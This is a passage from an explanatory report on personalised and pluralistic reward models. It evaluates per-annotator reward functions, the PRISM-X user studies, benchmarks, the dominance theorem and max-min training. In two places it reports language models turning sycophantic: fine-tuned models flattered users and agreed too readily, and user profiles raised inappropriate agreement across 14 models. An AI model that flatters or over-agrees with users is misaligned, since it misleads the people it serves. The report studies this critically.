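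Liu and colleagues tested their design on the five most prolific annotators of the Reddit summaries, with 5,373 labels from each. The design predicted held-out labels with 74.7% accuracy using one language model and 66.9% using another, compared with 73.3% and 66.1% for the best earlier method. The 0.8-point lead with the second model is close to what sampling error could produce. The test also provides little evidence of how well the design works for people who supply only ten or twenty labels.

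## Testing whether the learned differences belong to the annotators

A method that fits a reward function to each annotator will find differences between annotators even if they all want the same things. Two people with identical preferences still write different prompts and make different careless clicks, and a flexible model can fit those differences. To find out whether the learned differences belong to the annotators, a developer has to check that they help predict held-out labels, and that each annotator's learned differences help only with that annotator's labels.

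### A test in five steps

1. Hold out whole prompts, with every response to them, instead of single preference pairs.
2. Train a pooled reward model on the same data, with the same language model and the same effort at tuning.
3. Score each person's held-out pairs with another person's reward function.
4. Remove the personal part of the reward model and measure how much accuracy falls.
5. Plant a known difference between annotators and check that the method recovers it.

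The developer has to hold out whole prompts rather than single pairs, because pairs from the same prompt share responses. An annotator in Community Alignment who picks the best of four responses produces three pairs, all with the same winner. If two of those pairs are in the training data, a model can get the third right by memorizing which response won. When several annotators judged the same responses, the developer has to hold out that prompt for all of them.

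Swapping reward functions between people and removing the personal part can lead to different conclusions, so a developer needs to run both tests. The accuracies in this table are invented to show the patterns.

| Own reward function | Another person's | Pooled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64% | 67% | Personal differences that help prediction |
| 67% | 67% | 64% | A better model for everyone, with nothing personal in it |
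| 67% | 60% | 67% | Personal parts that differ but bring no benefit |

In the last row, the model has learned something about each person, but noise in the personal part cancels the gain. Using another person's reward function adds the noise without the gain. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) describes this pattern in video recommenders. Shuffling the weights between users lowered scores by about 1.2 percentage points in the clearest cases, but personal weights didn't improve prediction, even for users with little history.

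The planted difference guards against the opposite mistake of concluding that annotators do not differ when the method cannot detect differences. The simulated annotators must all judge the same responses. Eldagla and colleagues point out that if a language model wrote separate responses to suit each simulated person, one shared reward function could do well just by recognising tailored responses.

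### No measurable benefit on two datasets

Eldagla and colleagues carried out most of this procedure on PRISM and Community Alignment. Their method gives each person weights over shared reward functions and splits those weights in two:

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ.

The population part w̄ is the same for everyone, and δᵤ is person u's deviation from it. Setting every δᵤ to zero removes the personal part without retraining and leaves a single reward function. The reward functions are linear in embeddings from Skywork, a frozen public reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

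For 200 Community Alignment annotators, the full model correctly predicted about 67% of held-out labels, three percentage points more than Skywork itself. Setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six of the 9,010 held-out pairs. On both datasets, a person's own reward function predicted their labels no better than the reward function of another person chosen at random.

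A heavy penalty on the deviations could have shrunk them to zero, so the researchers tried nine penalty strengths, including no penalty. The personal terms didn't help at any of these strengths. They also didn't help the 37 annotators with the most data, who each had at least 250 pairs.

Adding personal terms slightly lowered the model's score on new users. The researchers fitted the shared functions on 140 annotators, then learned only a personal deviation for each of 60 others. The population part alone scored 66.6% on these new users. Adding a deviation learned from five labels lowered the score to 65.4%, and adding one learned from 50 labels lowered it to 66.1%.

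The method did find differences that the researchers had planted. For the 60 simulated users from the earlier comparison of signed and non-negative weights, accuracy was 91% with each person's own reward function, compared with 52% with one function for everybody. Over four runs, a person's own function beat another person's by 40 percentage points on average. The researchers then altered PRISM's real embeddings so that two groups had opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy was 83% with this planted difference and 54% without it.

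These controls are less reassuring than they look because the difference planted in PRISM was so large. Along the chosen direction, it was half the typical distance between two responses' embeddings. If that distance were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the typical difference along any one direction would be a sixty-fourth of it, and the planted difference would be about 32 times as large as that. Real embeddings aren't spread so evenly, but the control still provides little evidence about subtle preferences. Even among the simulated people, the method matched about half to somebody else's preferences.

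The comparison with a pooled model is also incomplete, because the population part came from a fit that included personal terms. On one split, the population part scored 70.5%, while a single reward function that the researchers fitted separately by logistic regression scored 64.9%. The personal terms may have helped training by absorbing individual quirks, even though they were useless afterwards, or the regression may have overfitted.

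Eldagla and colleagues limit their null result to what their method can recover from these embeddings and this much data. They don't rule out individual preferences that are weaker or take another form. They also kept only the English comparisons from Community Alignment, which discarded two thirds of the dataset and probably most of the annotators from France, Italy and Brazil. The sample may therefore have contained less disagreement than the full dataset.

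### A formatting fault that looked like success

The same researchers wanted to compare their method with LoRe, whose published accuracies were much higher than any they could obtain. They found that LoRe's released preprocessing code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a list. Converting the list to text for the language model added brackets, quotation marks and extra commas to the rejected response, so a reward model could use the punctuation to tell which response was preferred.

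Formatting both responses the same way cut LoRe's held-out accuracy from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model. LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the preprocessing had affected their numbers. Eldagla and colleagues corrected a second fault, which had replaced the pretrained model's reward direction with a column of weights from an unrelated layer.

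Held-out data could not expose the formatting fault, because the held-out pairs had the same brackets. Swapping reward functions between annotators would have exposed it, because every function had learned to rely on the brackets and would have scored about 0.98 on any annotator's pairs. A pooled model trained on the same files would have scored just as well.

An accuracy of 98% should have looked suspicious in any case, because people's own stated preferences can be much less consistent than that. When participants in PRISM-X both rated and ranked the same four conversations, Kirk and colleagues found that the participants' ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time.

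With the faults corrected, LoRe still fitted 99.5% of the training labels from Community Alignment but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones, three points below Skywork. A model with thousands of parameters can easily fit people's past choices almost perfectly, and doing so can make it worse at predicting their next ones.

### Asking the people themselves

For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues took a more direct approach and let people judge models trained on their own earlier labels. The 530 returning participants came from 52 countries and had given those labels two years before. Each of them talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which:

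- a personalised version, fine-tuned on PRISM with a learned vector for each participant
- a pooled version, fine-tuned on the same labels without the vectors
- the original model
- a prompted version, which received a written description of the participant

The fine-tuning used direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs, so the experiment tested policies rather than reward models. A reward model might capture a preference that a small policy's outputs don't reflect.

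In each of four conversations, participants typed an opening prompt and picked the best of four responses. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and stating what they would pay for a weekly subscription.

| | Personalised | Pooled | Original | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first-response choices | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
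| Rating, relative to the original | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Weekly price, relative to the original | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training accounts for three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personalised model led the pooled one by 1.46 points out of 100, a statistically significant lead. Its lead in first choices fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.054), and the final rankings showed no significant difference. Judging by the first-response figures, people choosing between only these two models would have picked the personalised one about 53% of the time.

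Even the 1.46 points may not reflect individual preferences, because no participant talked to a model personalised for someone else. Comparing each participant's own vector with the model's generic vector for unknown users would also have isolated the effect of individual preferences. Changing tastes probably don't explain the small margin, since 92% of participants agreed that their description of their preferences from two years earlier still applied.

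Both fine-tuned models partly learned a preference that most people share, for longer responses. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, the 49-character difference would multiply the odds by about 1.25, close to the pooled model's actual advantage of 1.31. Length can't explain the gap between the two fine-tuned models, because their responses were about equally long.

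Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic: they agreed too readily and flattered the user. On a scale from 1 to 10, an AI grader scored them 0.50 points higher than the other models for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for acting like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with these traits. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher. Kirk and colleagues worry that such traits please people in a short test but harm them over months of use. A reward model can pass every step of the procedure above and still favor these traits, because the procedure tests only whether the model predicts what people choose.

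### Simulated users don't stand in for individuals

The evidence for most of the methods in earlier sections comes at least partly from simulated users. Kirk and colleagues tested this practice by having GPT-4o repeat the experiment in the role of each participant, using that person's demographics and written preferences.

The simulated users reproduced the overall order of the four models but were poor at predicting individuals. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own. Guessing would give 25%, and the participants' own consistency was 69%.

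Simulated users were also much more alike than real ones, and far more sensitive to the order in which models were shown. In the version with its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model shown first as best 45% of the time and the model shown last only 7% of the time. A method could do well on such users by learning a few exaggerated types.

Other people's ratings aren't reliable substitutes for the user's own either. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that reward models' scores for personalised responses had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and that trained annotators agreed with one another only moderately. It concludes that the user is the best judge of a response personalised for them.

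### Benchmarks that disagree

Comparisons of VPL and PAL with pooled reward models on real text have produced conflicting results. They usually start from PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept users with at least five preference pairs, prompts that an AI judge rated as leaving room for personal taste, and pairs on which five language models' judgments differed. This left a median of 7 pairs per user for Chatbot Arena and 22 for PRISM.

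*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) retrained the same methods on that benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used different test data, with one question per user in three subject areas. The table shows accuracy, and its last two rows average the three areas.

| Source | Test data | Llama model | Pooled | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 3B | 69.0% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
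| Ryan and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 8B | 68.3% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 8B | 67.2% | 58.1% | 57.3% |
| Ryan and colleagues | PRISM | 3B | 61.7% | 58.3% | 56.8% |
| Ryan and colleagues | PRISM | 8B | 64.3% | 58.2% | 54.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | PRISM | 8B | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | One question per user | 3B | 70.4% | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | One question per user | 8B | 59.2% | 64.2% | 49.9% |

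Much of the pooled models' lead in the first six rows probably comes from their far larger training sets. Ryan and colleagues trained their pooled models on the unfiltered datasets, as did Zhang and colleagues. For Chatbot Arena, that meant 23,025 training examples in the original comparison. The filtered training set had only 23 users, who would supply roughly 235 pairs at the benchmark's average of about ten each. By the same estimate, the pooled model had about seven times as much data on PRISM, compared with a hundred times on Chatbot Arena, and its lead over VPL was 3–6 points instead of 12–13.

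In the fairer comparison by Lee and colleagues, VPL, PAL and LoRe all came within a point of the pooled model on PRISM.

The one result that favours VPL is no more trustworthy. Ma and colleagues found that, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, VPL beat the pooled model by 9.8 points on lifestyle questions and 6.1 on society and culture, but lost by one point on the arts. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, VPL lost in all three areas by at least 14 points. The smaller pooled model outscored the larger one by about 11 points on average, which suggests a problem in the larger one's training.

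VPL also wasn't designed for this test. Users with one question have no earlier labels for an encoder to use, so Ma and colleagues gave VPL either a written profile or, in the version shown in the table, no information about the user. Adding the profile to the 8B version improved its accuracy by 4.4 and 3.2 points in two areas and lowered it by 0.3 in the third. By their description, even the pooled baseline received some context about the user, so it wasn't strictly a pooled model.

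A model can do fairly well on these questions by judging general quality. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, one to meet the user's stated needs and the other to avoid them. Human raters found the second response less suited to the user and also somewhat less helpful in general. InternLM2 7B, a public reward model with no information about the user, averaged 71%, more than any model in the table. A simple classifier that counted only common words such as "the" and "of" reached 61–65% after training on part of the test data.

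The best evidence for real personal differences comes from P-GenRM, a language model that reads three of a user's earlier choices, writes out what the user seems to want and scores new responses accordingly. With the 8B Llama, its accuracy was 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, 5.5 and 2.1 points above the pooled model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the user's own choices with those of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%.

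That is close to the swap in the test procedure, and a drop of six to eight points is substantial. On PRISM, however, the swapped version did worse than the pooled model, so some of the drop comes from adding misleading information, not from losing the right information. P-GenRM also had training that the pooled model lacked, including worked examples from a stronger OpenAI model, so P-GenRM with no user history would be a better baseline than the pooled model.

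Adding choices also had an odd effect. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 59.8% with one earlier choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. If the model were gradually learning about a person, each new choice would normally bring a smaller gain than the last. Instead, the third choice raised accuracy by about eight points, more than the second did, and the fourth brought no improvement. The width of Ryan and colleagues' confidence intervals implies that the test set has only about 280 pairs, so chance may have shaped this pattern.

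Ryan and colleagues also ran a swap test on the written personas that SynthesizeMe produces. They asked an AI judge whether each persona matched what a PRISM participant had said they wanted from a language model. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the judge found a match 56% of the time for the right participant and 46–47% of the time for a random one. The personas contain some information about their owners, but most of the matches would also have occurred with a random participant.

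### Why the benefits are so small

VPL's designers developed it on simulated users of a few sharply different types, which can explain why a method like it performs disappointingly on real people. Eldagla and colleagues chose their settings using real annotators' labels, so reliance on simulated users can't explain their null result.

A shortage of labels is a better explanation, though only for weak differences. The test set was large enough to reveal a modest benefit. If the full model and the population part disagreed on 5% of the 9,010 held-out pairs, chance would typically shift the difference in accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, or somewhat more because pairs from one turn are related. A real gain of one point would probably have been visible. Learning a weak difference is harder than detecting its benefit. Fifteen pairs per person were enough to learn the huge planted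 difference, but even the larger number per person in Community Alignment may be too few to learn a slight preference.

There may also be little left to learn about a person once the model has seen the prompt. Kirk and colleagues suggest that PRISM's pooled model is already partly personalised, because people with different preferences ask about different things. *UXBench Pro* (2026) similarly found that user profiles and conversation history provide overlapping information, and that personalisation helped most when the right response depended on the user and the conversation didn't yet contain enough information about them. Personal terms would then be redundant on many ordinary prompts even if people disagree. Fixed prompts that many annotators answer, some of them twice, are a better test for disagreement.

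The embeddings may also explain the null result. Skywork learned to judge quality in general, which didn't require it to preserve features that please some people and annoy others. Neither planted control tests this, because both define people's preferences as directions in the embedding space, which the method is bound to be able to detect. P-GenRM reads the text itself and did find a benefit, which fits this explanation but could also come from its extra training. A developer could check by planting the difference in the text, for example by relabelling half the annotators' pairs to favour the response with more concrete examples. If the method missed that difference too, its null result on the original labels would be stronger evidence about the embeddings than about the people.

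## Using the set without merging it into one score

Suppose a plural set has passed these tests, so its members differ in the ways their groups differ. The most cautious way to use it is to act only where all the members agree. One response dominates another if every member of the set scores it higher:

A dominates B on prompt x when rₖ(x, A) > rₖ(x, B) for every member k.

Here are three groups' rewards for four responses to one prompt:

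| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 2 | 1 |

B dominates C because all three groups score B higher. The groups disagree on the other five pairs. For example, groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, but group 2 prefers B. Dominance therefore gives only a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. Here it rules out C and leaves A, B and D.

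Each check compares two rewards from the same group, so a developer could multiply group 1's column by 100 or add 50 to group 2's without changing the result. This is an advantage because the level and spread of a group's rewards are weak evidence of how much people care. By contrast, averaging the three columns would pick A with the table as it stands, but D if group 1's rewards were a tenth as large.

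However, dominance ignores how strong a preference is and how many people hold it. Group 3 prefers A to B by 0.1, so it chooses A about 52% of the time, but this preference counts as much as group 1's gap of 3. A group with 1% of the population can block a ranking as easily as one with 90%.

An unranked pair is different from a tie. If A and B were tied, any improvement to A would make it the better response. But adding 0.1 to all three of A's rewards leaves the pair unranked, because group 2 still prefers B. A single score can't reproduce this, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a similar point about individuals, who may have no overall preference between options that serve values they can't put on one scale.

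### The theorem behind dominance

The standard theory of rational choice represents a person's preferences with one utility function. It assumes completeness, meaning that the person can rank any two lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out what remains of the theory without that assumption.

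They keep two other conditions. Independence requires that if lottery p is at least as good as q, mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportions preserves the ranking. Continuity requires that a ranking which holds all along two converging sequences of lotteries also holds at their limits. They prove that a transitive ranking meets both conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

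p is at least as good as q if and only if average u under p ≥ average u under q, for every u in U.

The proof covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones. It uses "at least as good", whereas dominance requires every member to give a strictly higher score. Gorno (2017) addressed the strict case in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, showing that the set can be chosen so that a strictly better lottery has a strictly higher average under every function.

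The theorem also shows that two sets give the same ranking exactly when they generate the same functions through non-negative weighted sums, added constants and limits. Adding a fourth member that duplicates one of the first three, or is their average, would therefore not change the ranking. But we can't tell from the ranking whether the functions belong to several people or to one undecided person. The 2002 draft of the paper mentions both cases.

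A policy is a lottery over responses, so the theorem applies to policies too. A policy that gives A 40% of the time and D 60% has average rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.84 for the three groups. It dominates C, although neither A nor D does alone. No mixture of A and D dominates B, because group 1 would need the mixture to give A more than 40% of the time, and group 2 would need it to give A less than a third of the time.

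Some philosophers find the result about C suspicious. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) examines the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Ranking the mixture of A and D above C violates this principle. Everyone does better on average with the mixture than with C, but whichever response comes up, some group would have preferred C. The averages are a better guide for someone who will ask many questions than for someone who will ask only one.

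### How often all the members agree

If each member ordered a pair independently at random, all k members would agree with probability 2^(1 − k), because each member after the first would match the first member's order half the time. That gives 1/4 for three members and 1/128 for eight. Adding a member can remove a unanimous ranking but can't create one.

Real groups agree more often, because most people prefer a correct, clearly written answer to a confused one. Suppose each member's reward gap is the sum of a part shared by everyone and a part specific to that member, all drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Then all k members agree with probability 2 / (k + 1), which is 1/2 for three members and 2/9 for eight.

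Agreement among real people falls between the two formulas' predictions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) used data in which each person in a group of five ranked four statements written by a language model. The paper's error rates imply that all five people agreed on the order of about a quarter of the pairs. Random ordering would give 1/16, and the formula with a common part would give 1/3.

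A pooled reward model doesn't always preserve even these unanimous rankings. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss can rank a response above one that everybody prefers to it. This can happen even when a linear reward fits each person's own ranking perfectly. The model uses the same weights for every pair, so improving the fit on some pairs can reverse the ranking of another. A model that can give each response any score doesn't have this problem.

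Nasipuri and colleagues found that the fault occurs but is uncommon. A linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs, and a fit designed to preserve their order reversed 0.44%. Both figures come from the rankings used for fitting, so they don't measure how often reversals would occur on new statements.

Agreement can also be high because the responses are too similar, as in the earlier example where every reply to a grieving user was secular. Zhang and colleagues found that the English responses of 21 language models covered the value preferences of only 41% of the people they surveyed. Once a developer adds responses that express other values, one response will dominate the other in fewer pairs.

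Agreement between annotators also depends on the task. In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students judging pairs of responses in Chinese agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time.

Some of this disagreement is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, that is the rate we would expect if each person chose their real favourite 80% of the time. Eight such people with the same favourite would all choose it only 17% of the time. Developers should therefore test dominance on fitted group rewards, which average over many labels, rather than on single labels. Fitted rewards also contain errors. If each of eight rewards in the set orders a pair correctly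 90% of the time, with independent errors, all eight will order a truly unanimous pair correctly only 43% of the time.

### Serving each user by their own member

Dominance has ruled out C but doesn't rank A, B and D. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for an AI model to reflect disagreement: adapting to a chosen perspective, presenting every reasonable answer, or giving each answer as often as a population would. Halpern and colleagues apply all three to a set of reward functions by training one policy for each function.

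Under the first approach, group 1 gets A and the other two groups get D. Everyone gets their group's favourite, which no other response can dominate, and a small group does as well as a large one. This suits personal assistants, where one user's answer needn't affect anyone else.

The developer has to know which group a user belongs to. D gives someone from group 1 a reward of −1, which is lower than the reward from C. If the developer isn't sure of the group, B may be the safer choice, but deciding whether it is means weighing group 1's rewards against group 2's, a comparison that dominance doesn't require. Sorensen and colleagues add that broadly defined groups invite stereotyping, and that somebody must decide which perspectives a system should refuse to adopt.

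Serving people only what their group likes can also create an echo chamber. A group reward model rewards whatever its annotators chose, which may include answers that tell them they are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested a related risk with 3,298 messages, each designed to make a language model agree with an invented person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points (range 0.3 to 21.4). A profile of somebody else made little difference.

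That experiment used written profiles rather than reward models and looked at single replies. It is good evidence that knowing about a user can make a model too agreeable, but weaker evidence that people's views would narrow over months. Halpern and colleagues favour a small set for this reason. It limits how closely a system can tailor its answers to one person, though a large group of like-minded people can be an echo chamber too.

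### Showing several answers

The developer could instead show A, B and D together. Users then choose for themselves, and the system doesn't need to know their group. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Halpern and colleagues recommend it for advice, policy deliberation and brainstorming.

Its main danger is false balance. The misinformed group from the South African example could keep "Jacob Zuma" on the list next to the correct president, because dominance doesn't distinguish ignorance from a difference in values. Sorensen and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum level of public support or another filter for reasonableness, and stating how much support each answer has.

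The list also grows quickly as members are added. If three members rank four responses independently at random, an average of 2.9 responses remain after dominated ones are removed. With eight members, an average of 3.95 of the four remain.

A single unusual reward function can keep its highest-scoring option on the list, however low the others score it. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each reward function disagrees with a random annotator, and they treat a function as an outlier if its disagreement rate is far above the lowest achievable. They prove that when a set closely matches the population's preferences, a developer can remove extreme outliers without making the match much worse.

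A reward function that represents a real minority can look like an outlier. If 80% of people hold one set of preferences and 20% hold the exact opposite, the majority's reward function disagrees with a random person 20% of the time and the minority's disagrees 80% of the time. A developer who removes any function that disagrees more than twice as often as the best one would remove the minority's. The developer should find out why a function disagrees so often before removing it.

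Halpern and colleagues also suggest combining the answers into one consensus statement. This would be a fifth response, which the developer would have to score with every member of the set. A blend of A and D could be worse than B for all three groups.

### Sampling members in proportion to their share

The third approach picks a member at random for each request, with probability equal to its group's share of users, and returns that member's answer. If the three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20%, A and D each appear half the time. Over many requests, every group influences the output in proportion to its size, which a policy trained on a pooled reward doesn't ensure.

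Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling for creative work such as stories and images, where variety is valuable in itself. But sampling gives people their favourite answer less often than always choosing the majority's. If 80% of people favour one answer and 20% favour another, sampling gives people their favourite 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% for always choosing the majority's. Sampling raises the minority's chance from zero to 20% and lowers the majority's from 100% to 80%.

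Two people who ask the same question may get contradictory answers, which would be unacceptable for medical advice. Sorensen and colleagues warn that reproducing a population's views means reproducing harmful ones too, if they are common.

Matching the overall proportions doesn't guarantee that each group is well represented. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50% but misrepresents both groups.

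### When everyone must share one answer

Sometimes people have to share one answer. A city has to decide whether to close a street to cars, and an AI agent booking a restaurant for a team can choose only one. A safety rule that protects third parties has to apply to every user, whatever that user prefers. Wu and Bodhwani accept that merging preferences can be useful when a system must choose one action.

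In such cases, the developer can still avoid comparing groups by keeping the current response unless another dominates it. If the current response is C, the developer switches to B and stops there. If it is A, nothing changes, even though group 2 scores A the lowest of the four responses. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the starting point, and any group that benefits from the starting point can block a change.

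Combining changes on several prompts can avoid some of these vetoes. Replacing A with B changes the three groups' rewards by −3, +2 and −0.1. Suppose a change on another, equally common prompt would change them by +4, −1 and +0.3. Either change alone lowers at least one group's reward, but together they raise all three, by 1, 1 and 0.2. This method sums gains and losses within each group without comparing them across groups.

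If no such package exists, replacing A with B means accepting group 1's loss of 3 in exchange for group 2's gain of 2. To justify that choice, the developer needs a rule that weighs one group's rewards against another's, such as averaging or max-min aggregation.

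## Training one model for the worst-off group

Max-min aggregation settles trade-offs between groups in favour of whichever group is doing worst. In the earlier table of four responses, it picks B over A, because A leaves group 2 with a reward of −1 and B leaves nobody below 0.5. Chakraborty and colleagues turned this rule into a training objective for a single policy. They look for the policy π that maximises

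minᵤ ( average of rᵤ(x, y) ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. The penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group is lowest.

Their algorithm starts with group reward models, which they learn by clustering annotators, and then repeats three steps:

1. Estimate each group's average reward from the current policy's responses.
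2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning method (proximal policy optimisation), using only that group's reward model and the penalty.

As the lowest group's average rises, another group may become the lowest, and the updates then switch to that group.

There is another way to see what this does. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use a minimax theorem to show that max-min training is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the group rewards, with the weights that make the best achievable score as low as possible. A group that is never the worst off gets a weight of zero. If a developer already has a policy πₖ trained for each group, the max-min policy is proportional to

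π₁(y | x)^λ₁ · π₂(y | x)^λ₂ · …,

where the λs are the weights. In the 80/20 example with β at 1, the groups' own policies produce A 90% and 10% of the time. Equal weights give both responses √(0.9 × 0.1), so the combined policy produces each of them half the time. Finding the weights is much cheaper than another round of reinforcement learning. On a task with three objectives, Wang and colleagues report results as good as those of max-min training, or better.

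### Lotteries and averages

The best max-min policy often chooses randomly between responses. In the table of four responses, the best single response is B, whose lowest reward across the three groups is 0.5. A policy that gives A 37% of the time and D 63% does better, with average rewards of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.85 for the three groups (ignoring the penalty).

But on every request, either group 1 or group 2 gets a reward of −1, so B is safer for people who will use the system only once. A developer who wants B can score each response by its lowest group reward and train on that score as usual.

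Averaging over prompts hides losses in the same way. Suppose two prompts are equally common. One policy gives group A a reward of 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and gives group B the reverse. Another policy gives both groups 0.9 on both prompts. The max-min objective prefers the first policy because both groups average 1, even though one of the groups gets 0 on each prompt. Averaging can hide even larger losses on rare prompts. If one prompt in a hundred is about chest pain, a reward of −10 on that prompt lowers a group's average by only about 0.1.

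Sometimes a developer wants this trade-off, since a group may be happy to accept worse answers about recipes in exchange for better ones about religion. The objective can't distinguish that trade-off from a serious failure on one kind of prompt, so a developer should also check each group's rewards by topic.

### What the experiments compared

Chakraborty and colleagues tested max-min training on the three pairs of simulated groups from their clustering experiment. GPT-4, following each group's instruction, compared each trained policy's answers to 50 test prompts with those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B. The table shows how often the trained policy won. The ratios refer to policies trained on a single pooled reward model, with the two groups mixed in those proportions.

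| Group | Max-min | 1:1 | 2:1 | 6:1 | 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 57.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 54.8% | 55.1% |
| PhD | 60.0% | 52.0% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise | 54.5% | 53.7% | 55.6% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| Exhaustive | 56.0% | 54.0% | 51.7% | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| Friendly | 57.8% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 58.1% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly | 55.6% | 52.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% | 45.0% |

On the friendly and unfriendly pair, max-min training averages 56.67%, compared with 54.24% for the 1:1 pooled model and 50.50% for the 10:1 model. The 1:1 model is the fair comparison because the paper describes the max-min training users as evenly split between the two groups, so the 10:1 model differs in both data and method. Max-min training beats the 1:1 model by an average of 4.8 points on the first pair of groups, 1.4 on the second and 2.4 on the third.

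These leads are small for a test with 50 prompts, where a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. Max-min is ahead of the 1:1 model for all six groups, which is mildly encouraging, but five of the six leads are between 0.8 and 2.9 points.

We also can't tell from the table whether max-min training protects a small minority, because none of its max-min runs included one. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The policy trained on a pooled reward wrote positive but long-winded reviews, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. But a short, positive review satisfies both groups, so the experiment doesn't show how the method behaves when satisfying one group means disappointing the other.

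### When the group rewards aren't comparable

Max-min training requires identifying the worst-off group, which preference pairs can't do. They determine each group's rewards on a given prompt only up to an unknown constant, and the spread of a group's rewards reflects both how much its members care and how consistently they label.

Suppose group 1 gives response P a reward of 2 and response Q a reward of 0.9, while group 2 gives P 0.5 and Q 0.8. The lowest reward is 0.5 for P and 0.8 for Q, so max-min picks Q. If we add 2 to both of group 2's rewards, the lowest rewards become 2 for P and 0.9 for Q, so max-min picks P. Group 2 still prefers Q with the same probability, so no label could show which version of its rewards is right.

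Multiplying group 2's rewards by 4 also makes max-min pick P, since the lowest reward is then 2 under P and 0.9 under Q. This time the labels would differ, because group 2's probability of preferring Q rises from 0.57 to 0.77. Max-min perversely switches to P even though group 2 now prefers Q more strongly, because the multiplication makes group 2 look well off under either option.

Wang and colleagues warn that if one group's rewards are lower than every other group's for every response, that group alone determines the policy. A careless choice of constant is enough to cause this.

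### Choosing a baseline

A developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each group, and perhaps a unit. Wang and colleagues mention earlier methods that subtract a group's lowest reward on each prompt, and others that subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, give every reward the same average under a chosen base policy. Wang and colleagues themselves subtract

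β · ln( average of exp(r(x, y) / β) under the starting model ).

This expression equals the highest value of the training objective that a policy chosen for that group alone could reach on that prompt. Subtracting it makes each group's score the negative of its alignment gap, which is how much the group loses by not getting its own best policy. Max-min training on these scores therefore minimizes the largest gap.

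The table shows how often the max-min policy produces P under each choice, assuming that P and Q are the only responses, the starting model is equally likely to produce either, and β is 1.

| Adjustment to each group's rewards | Original rewards | Group 2 plus 2 | Group 2 times 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 75% | 75% |
| Subtract the lowest reward | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| Subtract the average under the starting model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
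| Subtract the group's own best value | 60% | 60% | 49% |
| Subtract the average, divide by the standard deviation | 50% | 50% | 50% |

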